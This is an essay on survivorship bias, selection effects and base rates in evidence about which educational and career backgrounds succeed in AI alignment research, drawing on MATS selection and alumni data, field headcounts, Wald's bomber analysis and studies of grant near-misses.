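# Survivorship bias and other limits of the evidence on which backgrounds succeed in alignment research

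## The question, the field and the available data

Alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on socially valuable work. Its career guide *AI safety technical research* describes a spectrum from running experiments on existing models to proving theorems or reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet. The guide also distinguishes research leads, who propose and direct projects, from contributors, who mostly carry them out.

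Far more people want to do alignment research than the field has places for, so advice about who does well at it is in steady demand. Much of this advice concerns background, meaning the degrees, discipline, jobs, earlier research and competition results a person has on entering the field. The evidence for it is thin, and the problem is usually which people are missing from the data.

The most familiar claim is about the PhD. 80,000 Hours says that the "vast majority of research leads have a PhD" and that someone who could get into a top-ten machine-learning PhD programme is on track to become a lead. The essay *more people getting into ai safety should do a phd* connects the degree with the same role, which involves generating and filtering research ideas and deciding how to respond to results. A related claim is that a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science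 prepares people well for theoretical alignment work.

Some people claim the opposite. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of entry routes for outsiders, notes that most of the programmes it lists don't ask for a PhD or previous machine-learning publications. 80,000 Hours reports that Google DeepMind's safety team once suggested a rough test for research engineers that was based on whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, with no mention of a degree.

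### Three questions in one sentence

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because people use them to answer different questions. Someone reading the sentence about research leads and PhDs may want to know how common PhDs are among leads, how often people with PhDs become leads, or whether the PhD made them leads. The sentence contains the answer only to the first question.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 research leads hold a PhD, and that 1,600 people with a PhD and 200 without one tried for the role. Then 5% of the PhD holders succeeded (80 of 1,600), compared with 10% of the others (20 of 200). PhD holders are four times as common among the leads, but they succeeded half as often. The 5% is a base rate, meaning the share of all people with a given background who succeed, counting those who tried and left in the total. Calculating it requires the number of people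 who tried, which a list of successful researchers doesn't include.

Even if PhD holders succeeded twice as often as everyone else, the degree might have contributed nothing, since doctoral programmes admit people who were already good at research or at least good at looking promising. 80,000 Hours partly concedes this when it says that fit shows in having a PhD "or being the sort of person that could get one". Its test for theorists is similarly whether they could have entered a top-ten mathematics or theoretical computer science programme if they had aimed their undergraduate years at it. A list of leads would look the same whether PhDs make people able or mark out people who already are, and the difference matters greatly to someone deciding whether to spend five years on one.

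### Some terms from statistics

Selection is any process that decides who enters the data. For example, a field might have 50 physicists and 50 philosophers, and a questionnaire might be posted on a web forum that 40 of the physicists but only 10 of the philosophers read. Even if every reader answers honestly and the answers are counted correctly, the field will appear to be 80% physicists, because more physicists read the forum.

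Research success is hard to observe directly, so anyone who studies it has to pick an observable outcome measure, such as papers, a job or a mentor's rating. The choice of measure can change which background looks better. If a former physicist publishes six papers in two years and finds no job, while a former software engineer publishes one and joins a leading lab, physics looks better when success is measured by papers, and engineering looks better when it is measured by jobs.

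Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose five fellows arrive at a programme with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 years of research experience and go on to write 1, 0, 2, 1 and 3 papers. The correlation between experience and papers is 0.69, which sounds strong. Without the fifth fellow, it falls to 0.32.

A confidence interval measures that sort of fragility by giving the range of plausible values for a quantity, given the sample. If 4 out of 20 people with some background succeed, the observed rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 42%. If 40 out of 200 succeed, the observed rate is still 20%, but the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%.

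### How many people work in the field

Samples in this field are bound to be small because the field is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety, up from his estimate of 300 for 2022. He estimated that another 500 work in governance, policy and advocacy. Technical AI safety is somewhat broader than alignment, and his categories include AI security and testing models for dangerous abilities.

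McAleese began from a list of 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 full-time equivalents between them. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, followed by the AI company Anthropic with 40. Several have only one person. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess at its size.

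In the comments, one reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list has 30. Another noticed that McAleese's revisions of earlier years had all gone upwards, as if he kept discovering people who had been in the field for some time. The reader calculated that, on this pattern, the current total would be 50–100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. That is probably too high, because McAleese replied that he had not only added organisations but also changed how he projected the numbers back. He had previously assumed that each organisation grew from one person, but now he gives it its present size from the year of its founding, which raises the early figures even if nobody was missed. He agreed that his count may leave out many staff who work on safety only some of the time. The true figure is therefore probably above 600, but nobody has established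 by how much. In spring 2026, people writing about hiring in the field were still asking for a new count.

### Whom the data cover

Interviews are the easiest evidence to collect, but they cover people who succeeded. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, for example, draws on interviews with working researchers and includes a warning about survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only those who remained or succeeded.

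Surveys reach more people, but often not the people this question is about. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together several from 2021 and 2022. One, from early 2021, was aimed at anybody interested in AI safety, and one of its organisers guessed that half the respondents came from the audience of a single video-maker. Another has 61 responses from participants in an introductory course, and a third covers machine-learning researchers in general. There are also close to 100 interviews with AI researchers, only 39% of whom had heard of AI alignment. These sources help show what newcomers want and what outsiders think, but none of them measures success in alignment research.

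A survey by AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, comes closer to covering the people who work in the field. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report answers from about 125 alignment researchers. They recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people in the field, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

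On McAleese's growth curve, AE Studio's 125 respondents would be perhaps a quarter of the field in 2024, which is a good sample if they are representative. One commenter doubted that they were, because he expected a long questionnaire from a little-known company to put off busy senior people. That would leave a junior sample, often without full-time posts, with organisation leaders drawn from small and informal groups. AE Studio answered that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work, that about 75% had done it for more than a year, and that the employers they named included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The funding figure reasonably addresses the worry that the respondents were hobbyists. The list of employers is weaker evidence, because an organisation appears on it if a single person there responded.

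Even a perfect sample would not have settled much about backgrounds, since the questions were about personality, moral values and opinions about the field. Berg and colleagues came closest when they asked which quality makes a researcher most effective, and what respondents thought others would say. Respondents overestimated by about two and a half times how much their colleagues value high intelligence, and underestimated how much they value a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate. These answers reflect what researchers believe leads to success, and those beliefs may be wrong.

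Training programmes publish reports on where their graduates went, and outsiders have compiled profiles of alumni. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship that matches applicants with mentors, has surveyed its alumni, for example in the third quarter of 2025. All of these sources cover only people whom a programme had admitted, but MATS has also released results about applicants it turned down.

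### How MATS selects its fellows

Those results come from MATS (2026), hereafter the MATS selection analysis, a set of 31 statistical write-ups on applicants and fellows in five cohorts, 6.0 to 10.0. The latest of these, 10.0, ran in summer 2026 and was the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally. In earlier cohorts, each "stream" (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared project area) reviewed its own applications.

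Selection for the summer cohort had three stages. In the first, applicants described their background and motivation and picked one or more research tracks, and a large language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second, the model scored the remaining applications against written rubrics, and these scores determined who advanced. In the third, applicants chose particular streams, and each stream reviewed and ranked its own candidates. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), one of the 31 write-ups, gives the counts. The track columns overlap because applicants could pick several tracks, and the table leaves out the two policy and governance tracks.

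| Stage | All applicants | Empirical track | Theory track | Compute Infrastructure track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 | 687 | 277 |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 1,592 | 600 | 214 |
| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 638 | 229 | 69 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 147 | 75 | 14 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 | 36 | 6 |

Offers went to 5.7% of applicants. The other 63 applicants whom a stream had ranked went on a waiting list. The number of applicants to this one cohort was more than three times McAleese's count of people in the entire technical field.

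Background enters the process most visibly at the second stage. For the empirical track MATS gives the scoring formula:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is weighted 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Before counting the research-skills score, MATS multiplies it by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams in question, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

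On a ten-point scale invented for this example, a mathematician might score 8 for research skills, 4 for machine-learning engineering, 5 for software, 10 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills. The technical execution score is then 5.5. The composite is about 5.2 if MATS judges the research experience distant, and about 6.8 if it judges it directly relevant. In both cases, the perfect mathematics mark contributes 0.7 points, because mathematics carries 7% of the total weight. If a later study finds few pure mathematicians among the empirical fellows, this formula will be part of the reason.

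### Where the MATS figures come from

The MATS selection analysis has no named author, though it is written in the first person singular. It was generated on 10 May 2026 to help design the autumn cohort. The writer had mentors' evaluations and application records with personal details removed, which suggests someone inside the programme or working for it. The published results are aggregates, so an outside reader cannot rerun the calculations.

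In its favour, MATS is open about its faults. Its notes describe a software bug that would have silently emptied several columns if the writer had not caught it, and a mix-up in the summer application form that swapped two panels of questions. MATS also discloses that it made no overall correction for the number of comparisons. This matters with 31 analyses, because testing twenty unrelated traits at the usual 95% level will on average make one look significant by luck. The writer therefore mainly trusts results that recur in several cohorts.

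The text and the tables sometimes disagree. According to the text, about 600 applicants reached stage 3 and about 30% of those were ranked by a stream, but the tables give 804 and 23.5%. The text also describes the Theory and Compute Infrastructure tracks as passing more people than the Empirical track at most stages. In the tables, Compute Infrastructure passed a smaller share than Empirical did at every stage, and Theory passed a larger share at only one. The tables are more reliable where the two differ, because they count application records and the text looks like a summary from memory or from an earlier draft.

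The analysis's main outcome measure is whether at least one stream ranked the applicant, so nearly all of its findings are about success at getting in. Mentors' ratings of the research itself exist only for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, because the summer 2026 fellows had only just started.

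## Survivorship bias: the people missing from the record

Nearly all the figures on alignment researchers describe people who were still visible when somebody counted them. People who tried the work and left don't appear on team pages and rarely fill in alumni questionnaires. Their absence skews the figures because they usually differ from the people who stayed. The classic case of this problem comes from the Second World War.

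### Wald's aircraft

The mathematician Abraham Wald spent the Second World War in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In the popular story, American officers show him that returning bombers have most of their bullet holes in the fuselage, and they propose to put armour there. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit in the engines never came back.

The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are dry and technical and contain no advice about armour, and his group generally answered the questions it got and left decisions to the military. There is better evidence for the officers' mistake. W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, recalled in 1980 that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits. Conversable Economist's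 *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes from the same recollection, where Wallis calls Wald's analysis ingenious work that "has never seen the light of day". The red dots on the aeroplane outline that usually goes with the story are not Wald's data. According to *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, a conference speaker named Cameron Moll made them up for his slides around 2005.

In the memoranda, published as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), he worked out how much can be inferred about the lost planes from the returning ones. In one of his invented examples, 359 of 400 planes return from a mission: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down the other 41, which nobody could inspect, and that every hit was equally dangerous, however many the plane had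 already taken.

Let q be the chance of surviving one hit. A plane that takes two hits then returns with probability q², so the 29 planes that came back with two hits are a fraction q² of all the planes that took two. Dividing 29 by q² gives the full number, including the lost ones. The same step works for every number of hits, and the results must add up to the 160 planes that did not come home untouched:

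68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is q = 0.85, so each hit had a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. Wald then compared where the holes were with where they would have been if bullets landed evenly over the surface. The chance of surviving a hit to a given part is that part's share of the holes, divided by its share of the area, times 0.85. For the engines, that is 0.193 / 0.269 × 0.85, or 61%.

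| Part | Share of surface area | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance that a hit there downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The fuselage has the most holes and is one of the safest places to take a hit. Nobody can work this out from the holes alone, because it also depends on the area column, which comes from outside the record of survivors. Wald showed why with an extreme case. If every hole on every returning plane is in one part, then either the enemy never hits the other parts or every hit there is fatal, and the returning planes look the same in both cases. He suggested getting the missing information from the known spread of the enemy's guns, or by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they landed. The publisher of Wald's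 memoranda notes that analysts later applied the method to data from Korea and Vietnam.

Suppose, similarly, that the team pages of alignment organisations list no former biologists. Perhaps no biologist has tried the work, or perhaps many have and all of them left. A biologist deciding whether to try would draw opposite conclusions from these two histories, but the team pages would look the same in both cases. To tell which happened, the biologist would need to know how many biologists tried, a number that plays the same role here as Wald's area column.

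### Why risky routes look good

In Wald's problem, the missing cases hide a danger. Jerker Denrell, a professor of organisational behaviour, argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that missing cases can also make a useless gamble look like a good idea. He pointed out that anyone who studies existing companies sees only the survivors of a process that has removed a large share of the original population. Risky practices may then seem to go with good performance even if they have no relation to it among all the companies that ever tried them.

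Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn a return of 5%, while among 100 risky firms half earn 25% and half lose 15%. Both groups average 5%. If every firm that loses more than 10% closes, the survivors are 100 cautious firms earning 5% and 50 risky firms earning 25%. Someone who surveys only the firms still in business would conclude that taking risks greatly increases returns.

Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said they were unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought people would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", since an entrepreneur who gives up early or can't raise money can't lose much. He also noticed that people call the same decision visionary when it works out and reckless when it doesn't, so even the failures we know about tend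 to teach us less than they should.

Research careers can produce the same illusion. In an invented example, 1,000 people enter alignment research by each of two routes. Route A might be a steady path through a university, and Route B might be quitting a job to pursue one's own idea.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Entered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stayed | 300 | 50 |
| Excelled | 10 | 20 |
| Excelled, as a share of those who stayed | 3.3% | 40% |
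| Excelled, as a share of those who entered | 1% | 2% |

Route B looks twelve times better than Route A among the people who stayed, but only twice as good among everyone who entered. On Route B, 95% of entrants left, compared with 70% on Route A. Whether B is the better choice depends on what happened to the 950 people who left it and how much they minded. A person with savings and an easy way back into a good job might reasonably pick B for the extra percentage point, but someone without them might not.

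Because everyone who excelled also stayed, the success rate among stayers equals the success rate among entrants divided by the share who stayed. Route A kept 30% of its entrants and Route B kept 5%, so counting only stayers multiplies B's advantage by six, from a real twofold to an apparent twelvefold. If only 10 people had excelled on Route B, the two routes would have had the same success rate among entrants, but B's success rate among stayers would still have been six times A's.

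The background that loses more of its entrants therefore gets the larger boost in apparent success. For example, software engineers may find it easier than philosophers to return to a well-paid job when their research goes badly. If so, the engineers who remain will mostly be those whose research went well, and engineering will look like better preparation than it is. Correcting for this requires knowing how many people of each background left.

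### Where people drop out of the data

People can go missing from the record at several points, even before any organisation has a file on them. Someone who reads that most research leads have a PhD and decides not to apply will never appear in any dataset about alignment. If they would have been good at alignment research, the datasets won't show that their decision was a mistake.

The next group is people who apply and don't get in, such as the 2,077 who received no offer for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS. The statistics MATS has published on them describe them only as they were when they applied, so they don't show whether someone went on to do excellent research elsewhere or gave up after a month.

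Others get in and later leave the field. McAleese's headcount relied on sources such as team pages, which are good for finding current staff. His total leaves out former staff of the three organisations he listed as no longer active, unless they moved to another organisation on the list. Conversable Economist mentions a starker example from medicine, where studies of patients in trauma units leave out people who died on the way.

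People who can still be traced may ignore a questionnaire, and some remove a programme from their public profile. Such removals matter for the largest dataset on graduates of AI safety fellowships, which Chris Clay compiled from the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which specialises in AI governance. He found that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. When asked about frontier AI companies, he estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at one outside its safety teams.

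Clay described these figures as directional. He had used AI tools to extract the data and had judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. He could only include people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimated was a third to a half of all alumni.

The MATS figures allow a rough check on that estimate. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment notice, lists 446 fellows so far, so Clay's 218 profiles cover 49% of them. A commenter on his work suggested that some of the others may have left AI safety for fields where nobody has heard of MATS, and so dropped it from their profiles. Others may have become senior enough in AI safety to remove it, for example to cut down on messages from strangers. The commenter thought leaving the field was the more likely reason, in which case Clay's 80% is too high. If most of the missing people are senior researchers, it is too low.

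Clay found it encouraging that his figure matched the one from MATS, which also says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures could be missing the same leavers. The alumni who are easiest for a programme to track are probably also the ones who are happy to advertise their connection with it.

The MATS figure also now covers a different group. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, an earlier notice, applied the 80% to alumni who had graduated before 2025, while the summer 2026 notice applies it to alumni in general. According to the newer notice, about three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. If the newer figure includes people on the extension, it partly measures how many fellows MATS is still paying.

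### How far the 80% could be from the truth

Without knowing anything about the missing people, it is still possible to say how much difference they could make. Suppose Clay found half of all alumni and 80% of those are in AI safety. If every missing person has left the field, the overall share is half of 80%, which is 40%. If every missing person is still in it, the share is 40% plus the missing 50%, or 90%. The truth must lie between these worst-case bounds. In general, with a share r of the people observed and a proportion p of those still in the field:

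lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − r, the share of people missing, whatever the observed people report. So a survey of half the alumni leaves a range 50 points wide even if every respondent gives the same answer. More careful questions or better statistics won't narrow that range.

The same calculation works for any alumni survey with a known response rate. For example, 72 alumni replied to the survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 46% of those MATS asked. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned) and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

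| Data | Share of alumni observed | Still in the field, among those observed | Lowest possible overall | Highest possible overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay's profiles, if he found half | 50% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Clay's profiles, if he found a third | 33% | 80% | 27% | 93% |
| MATS survey, 2024 | 46% | 78% | 36% | 90% |

These ranges assume that the observed people are classified correctly, which for Clay's profiles is a matter of judgement. In other respects they are too pessimistic, because hardly anyone believes that every missing fellow has left. A reasonable assumption about the missing people can narrow the range a good deal. Wald made a similar kind of assumption about his aircraft. In one memorandum, he stopped assuming that all hits are equally dangerous and supposed instead that each hit cut the chance of surviving the next by between 10% and 20%. He could no longer calculate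 a single answer, but he showed that, in his example, the chance of surviving a first hit lay between 84% and 97%.

If missing fellowship alumni are at least half as likely as the visible ones to be in AI safety, but no more likely, then between 40% and 80% of them are still in the field. The overall share would then be between 60% and 80% if Clay found half of all alumni, and between 53% and 80% if he found a third. That would still be a fairly impressive retention rate. However, it depends on a guess about people nobody has contacted, and the upper limit may be too low if many senior researchers have tidied up their profiles.

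Comparisons between backgrounds are even less certain, because people are missing from both groups. Suppose that 80% of the visible physicists and 60% of the visible philosophers among the alumni are still in the field, and that half of each group is missing from the record. The true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90% for physicists and from 30% to 80% for philosophers. The observed gap is 20 points in favor of physicists, but the true gap could be anywhere from 60 points in their favor to 40 points in favor of philosophers. Clay hasn't made such a comparison, but he lists the relation between academic background and later path among the questions his dataset might help to answer.

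### The 2025 survey of MATS alumni

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies from people in cohorts 1.0 to 8.1, about 28% of its roughly 446 alumni. Answering was voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented. Even if every respondent worked in AI safety, the survey alone would show only that at least about 28% of alumni do.

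The published analysis covers 106 of the respondents, from cohort 4.0 onwards. In its main table, between 83% and 100% of respondents in each of nine groups worked at an AI safety organisation, or about 101 of the 106 overall. The written summary beneath the table gives a range of 50% to 80% or more and doesn't explain the difference. A third of the respondents came from the two newest groups, 8.0 and 8.1, and had had little time to leave.

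The frontier-lab column is hard to believe. By the table's percentages, about 86 of the 106 respondents worked at a frontier lab, including all 18 from cohort 8.1. But according to the notice for cohort 9.0, just over 200 of some 450 alumni were at a long list of organisations that included government institutes and non-profits as well as the three largest American labs. Either the column measures something other than current employment at a lab, or the coding contains an error. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the neighbouring column on safety organisations deserves some suspicion too.

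MATS recommends treating the survey as evidence about the upper limit of the programme's impact. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it isn't a strict limit like the worst-case bounds. Blank answers were counted as "no", so an alumnus who skipped the question about funding appears as unfunded, which lowers the figures. Busy senior alumni may also have been less inclined to reply. These effects are probably smaller than the upward bias from enthusiastic respondents, but nobody has measured any of them.

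Respondents also chose what they thought MATS had done for them. Greater research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The summary's claim that connections and a stronger CV dominate the answers is right only if the last three are added together. These are the opinions of people for whom things mostly went well. Alumni who learned little, or who used the contacts and then left, had less reason to answer.

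### Testing whether the leavers explain a result

Worst-case bounds show how bad the problem could be. With a complete list of everyone who started, researchers can also check whether the people who left account for a particular finding. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) did this in *Early-career setback and future career impact* for biomedical scientists who applied for the R01, a major research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

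The researchers had the record of every R01 application ever submitted, including the failures. They picked junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 and whose scores fell close to the funding cutoff. Of these, 561 narrowly won a grant and 623 narrowly missed one. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 11 characteristics they compared, such as earlier papers, citations and the standing of their institution. The winners then received grants averaging $1.3 million over five years.

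Over the next ten years, the near misses who stayed active published about as many papers each as the narrow winners, but a larger share of their papers were hits, meaning papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. One possible explanation is that failure taught them something or made them work harder.

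Survivorship bias offers another explanation. A year after the decision, the share of scientists still active in the NIH system was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses than among winners. If rejection had driven out the weaker scientists, the remaining ones would look better on average even though nobody had improved. Wang and colleagues call this the screening hypothesis, and the same mechanism made Route B look so good.

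To test it, they gave the winners the same advantage artificially. They removed narrow winners until the same proportion remained in both groups, choosing those with the fewest hits and the most papers because removing them would help the winners most. In round numbers, if 90 of 100 winners and 79 of 100 near misses had stayed, the test would drop the 11 winners with the worst records. This roughly assumes the worst case, that the near misses who left were the least promising of their group.

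After the removal, the near misses' odds of producing a hit were still 1.17 times the winners'. Without it, they were 1.25 times the winners' in the first five years and 1.19 times in the next five. The leavers therefore explain at most part of the advantage. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a regression discontinuity, which estimates the effect of a cutoff by comparing people just above and just below it.

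This is strong evidence that something other than screening was at work, but the removal test assumes that everyone who stayed after a near miss would also have stayed after a win. That seems plausible for most people, though a few may have stayed only because the rejection made them determined to prove a point. Also, "leaving" here means that a scientist stopped applying to the NIH, which is not quite the same as leaving research.

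The result also isn't a reason to welcome rejection, because it applies only to those who carried on. The near misses who stayed had a 21% higher hit rate than the winners, but there were at least 11% fewer of them. If active people in both groups published the same number of papers each, and those who left published nothing, the near misses as a group would have produced at most about 7% more hit papers than the winners. Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good by 12.6 percentage points.

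MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-time ones, mostly because they get through the early stages more often. Among applicants who reach stage 3, the difference is much smaller. Perhaps people improve between attempts, or perhaps only the more capable and determined ones try again, which would be survivorship bias. MATS can't yet separate these explanations, and its analysis recommends recording each returning applicant's earlier cohort and result.

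## Famous researchers and base rates

People who argue about backgrounds tend to cite famous researchers, such as Paul Christiano in defense of the PhD or Chris Olah, who has no degree, against it. Even if nobody had ever left the field, a newcomer couldn't work out from these names alone how likely people with either background are to succeed.

Suppose that 50 alignment researchers count as celebrated and that 15 of them, or 30%, have no PhD. A newcomer without a PhD needs the base rate instead, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Reading the upright bar as "among", it runs:

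P(celebrated | no PhD) = P(no PhD | celebrated) × P(celebrated) / P(no PhD)

If 5,000 people entered the field and 4,000 of them had no PhD, the same rule in counts is:

(15/50) × (50/5,000) / (4,000/5,000) = 15/4,000 = 0.4%

The 50s and the 5,000s cancel, leaving the 15 celebrated people without a PhD divided by all 4,000 entrants without one. The 15 comes from the list of famous names, but the 4,000 doesn't, and changing the 4,000 can reverse the conclusion.

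| | If 4,000 of the 5,000 entrants had no PhD | If 1,000 of the 5,000 entrants had no PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without a PhD | 15 of 4,000 = 0.4% | 15 of 1,000 = 1.5% |
| Success rate with a PhD | 35 of 1,000 = 3.5% | 35 of 4,000 = 0.9% |

With the same list of 50 names, PhD holders succeed about nine times as often as the others in the first case and a little over half as often in the second.

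A rough idea of the pool can be enough to compare backgrounds. A background does better than average if it is more common among the celebrated than among the entrants. Here, people without a PhD did better than average if they made up less than 30% of entrants, and worse if they made up more. This comparison doesn't give anyone's actual chances. If 50,000 people had entered in the same proportions, every rate in the table would be ten times lower.

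### Three careers

Olah is known for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and he co-founded Anthropic. He told his story in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He left university in Toronto to support an acquaintance who faced false terrorism charges. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked instead of going back. He spent about a year on 3D printing before he switched to machine learning. The writer and researcher Michael Nielsen then treated him much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Olah also spent a week writing an email to Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning professor, who accepted him as a PhD student, but he instead interned at Google for two years.

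Christiano followed a more conventional route. According to *Paul Christiano* (2024), his official biography from NIST, the US standards agency, he has a mathematics degree from MIT and a computer science PhD from Berkeley. He ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he did pioneering work on training models from human feedback, and he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research. In his MATS profile, *Paul Christiano*, he writes that he now directs ARC and advises NIST.

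Neel Nanda falls between the two. His website lists a 2020 pure mathematics degree from Cambridge, internships in quantitative finance, and interpretability work at Anthropic under Olah. By age 26, he was leading a team at Google DeepMind without a PhD.

Each of these careers fits several descriptions. Christiano could be cited as evidence for PhDs, mathematics degrees, famous universities or competition mathematics (he won a silver medal at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad). Olah is the standard example of success without credentials, but Bengio's offer means he could also get into a good PhD programme. The 80,000 Hours career guide treats that as a sign of fit, so his career is consistent with both the guide's advice and the opposite advice.

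Successful people's advice can differ just as much. Robert Wiblin, the podcast's host, quotes Nanda as saying it is "completely false" that people need to finish a PhD, and as telling them to leave if a better opportunity comes along. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike, who has a doctorate and was then at DeepMind, recommended a degree in computer science and mathematics, then a published paper, then a PhD. Both men recommend something close to what they did themselves, but Olah doesn't. He thinks almost everyone who emails him to ask whether to go to university should go, because working without outside pressure takes self-discipline that people often lack.

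### Why people retell the unusual paths

80,000 Hours recorded so much with Olah that it released two podcast episodes, one on his research and one on his life. The show notes for the second begin by calling his career path fascinating and unconventional. An episode about working at a top lab with a degree, rather than without one, would have had a much harder time finding listeners. When Nanda appeared on the podcast, Wiblin began by pointing out that Nanda was just 26. NIST's biography of Christiano mentions his doctorate only in its last sentence, because a doctorate is unsurprising in a senior researcher.

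People reuse unusual career stories. 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a collection of career advice from 16 former guests, includes a segment in which Olah talks about unusual combinations of skills. In the original interview, Wiblin wondered whether Olah's path was "just too weird to be generalizable", but a listener may remember the path and forget that caveat.

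Suppose people retell the careers of the 15 celebrated researchers without PhDs three times as often as those of the 35 with PhDs. For every 35 stories about PhD holders, a listener then hears 45 about people without PhDs, so 56% of the stories are about people without PhDs, although they make up only 30% of the celebrated researchers. If 4,000 of the 5,000 entrants had no PhD, PhD holders were about nine times as likely to become celebrated. A listener who knew that figure for the entrants, but took the stories as a fair sample of the celebrated researchers, would estimate that PhD holders were only about three times as likely.

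### The eleven interviews

Interviewing a range of people about their careers should help, because the interviewer isn't relying on the stories that happen to circulate. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, part of a project at Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety work, draws on interviews with eleven people from a variety of organisations, roles and subfields. The interviewer warned readers that the eleven were not a random sample and that survivorship bias could affect the results.

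All eleven had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often computer science or mathematics. Most had done research as undergraduates. Three had dropped out of a PhD, and almost all the others had finished one or were still working on one. All at least knew the effective altruism or rationalist communities, which have long taken an interest in risks from AI, and many had attended programmes for early-career researchers.

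Ten of the eleven people profiled had at least started a PhD, but six were still doctoral students. One asked not to be considered an AI safety researcher, and another had moved from technical research to strategy. So the group consists partly of promising people near the start of their careers, which is reasonable for advice on entering the field but makes it a poor sample of people who had succeeded.

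One reader replied with a count, based on team pages and LinkedIn, of research staff who had at least started a PhD. It found 1 of 8 at Redwood Research, 5 of 11 at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and 1 of 2 at ARC. Another reader reported that 12 of Anthropic's 24 technical staff had a PhD, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning, though the company had since hired two people with machine-learning doctorates. Anthropic is now many times that size, so these counts mainly show how much the answer depends on which organization is counted.

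If we assume that half of all entrants had started a PhD, doctoral study would seem to multiply the chance of success by ten, since ten of the eleven interviewees had started one. At Redwood, MIRI and ARC together, the count is 7 of 21, and the same assumption would make doctoral study halve the chance of success. The reader who made the second count worried that PhDs might be underrepresented at those organisations. The worry is fair, and a similar one applies to the interviews, where PhDs might be overrepresented.

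The other patterns are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. If nearly everyone who tries alignment research has a technical degree, the fact that all eleven researchers had one is not evidence that it helps. The link with effective altruism may reflect how people hear about the field, or whom Nonlinear was likely to know.

One commenter became a chief technology officer after a great deal of embedded programming (writing software for devices such as appliances and cars), but wouldn't recommend that route to others who want the job. He argued that not everything in a successful person's history contributed to their success. The interviewer agreed that the interviewees' degrees weren't exactly a recommendation, but still thought it useful to know what others had done. When someone suggested a follow-up quantitative survey, the interviewer liked the idea but had no concrete plans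 for one and was slightly wary of sending the same people another questionnaire.

### The education of MATS applicants

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* provides the closest thing to a count of entrants. It gives applicants' education levels, for completed applications only. The last column below isn't in the original and shows what remains after adding up the four levels.

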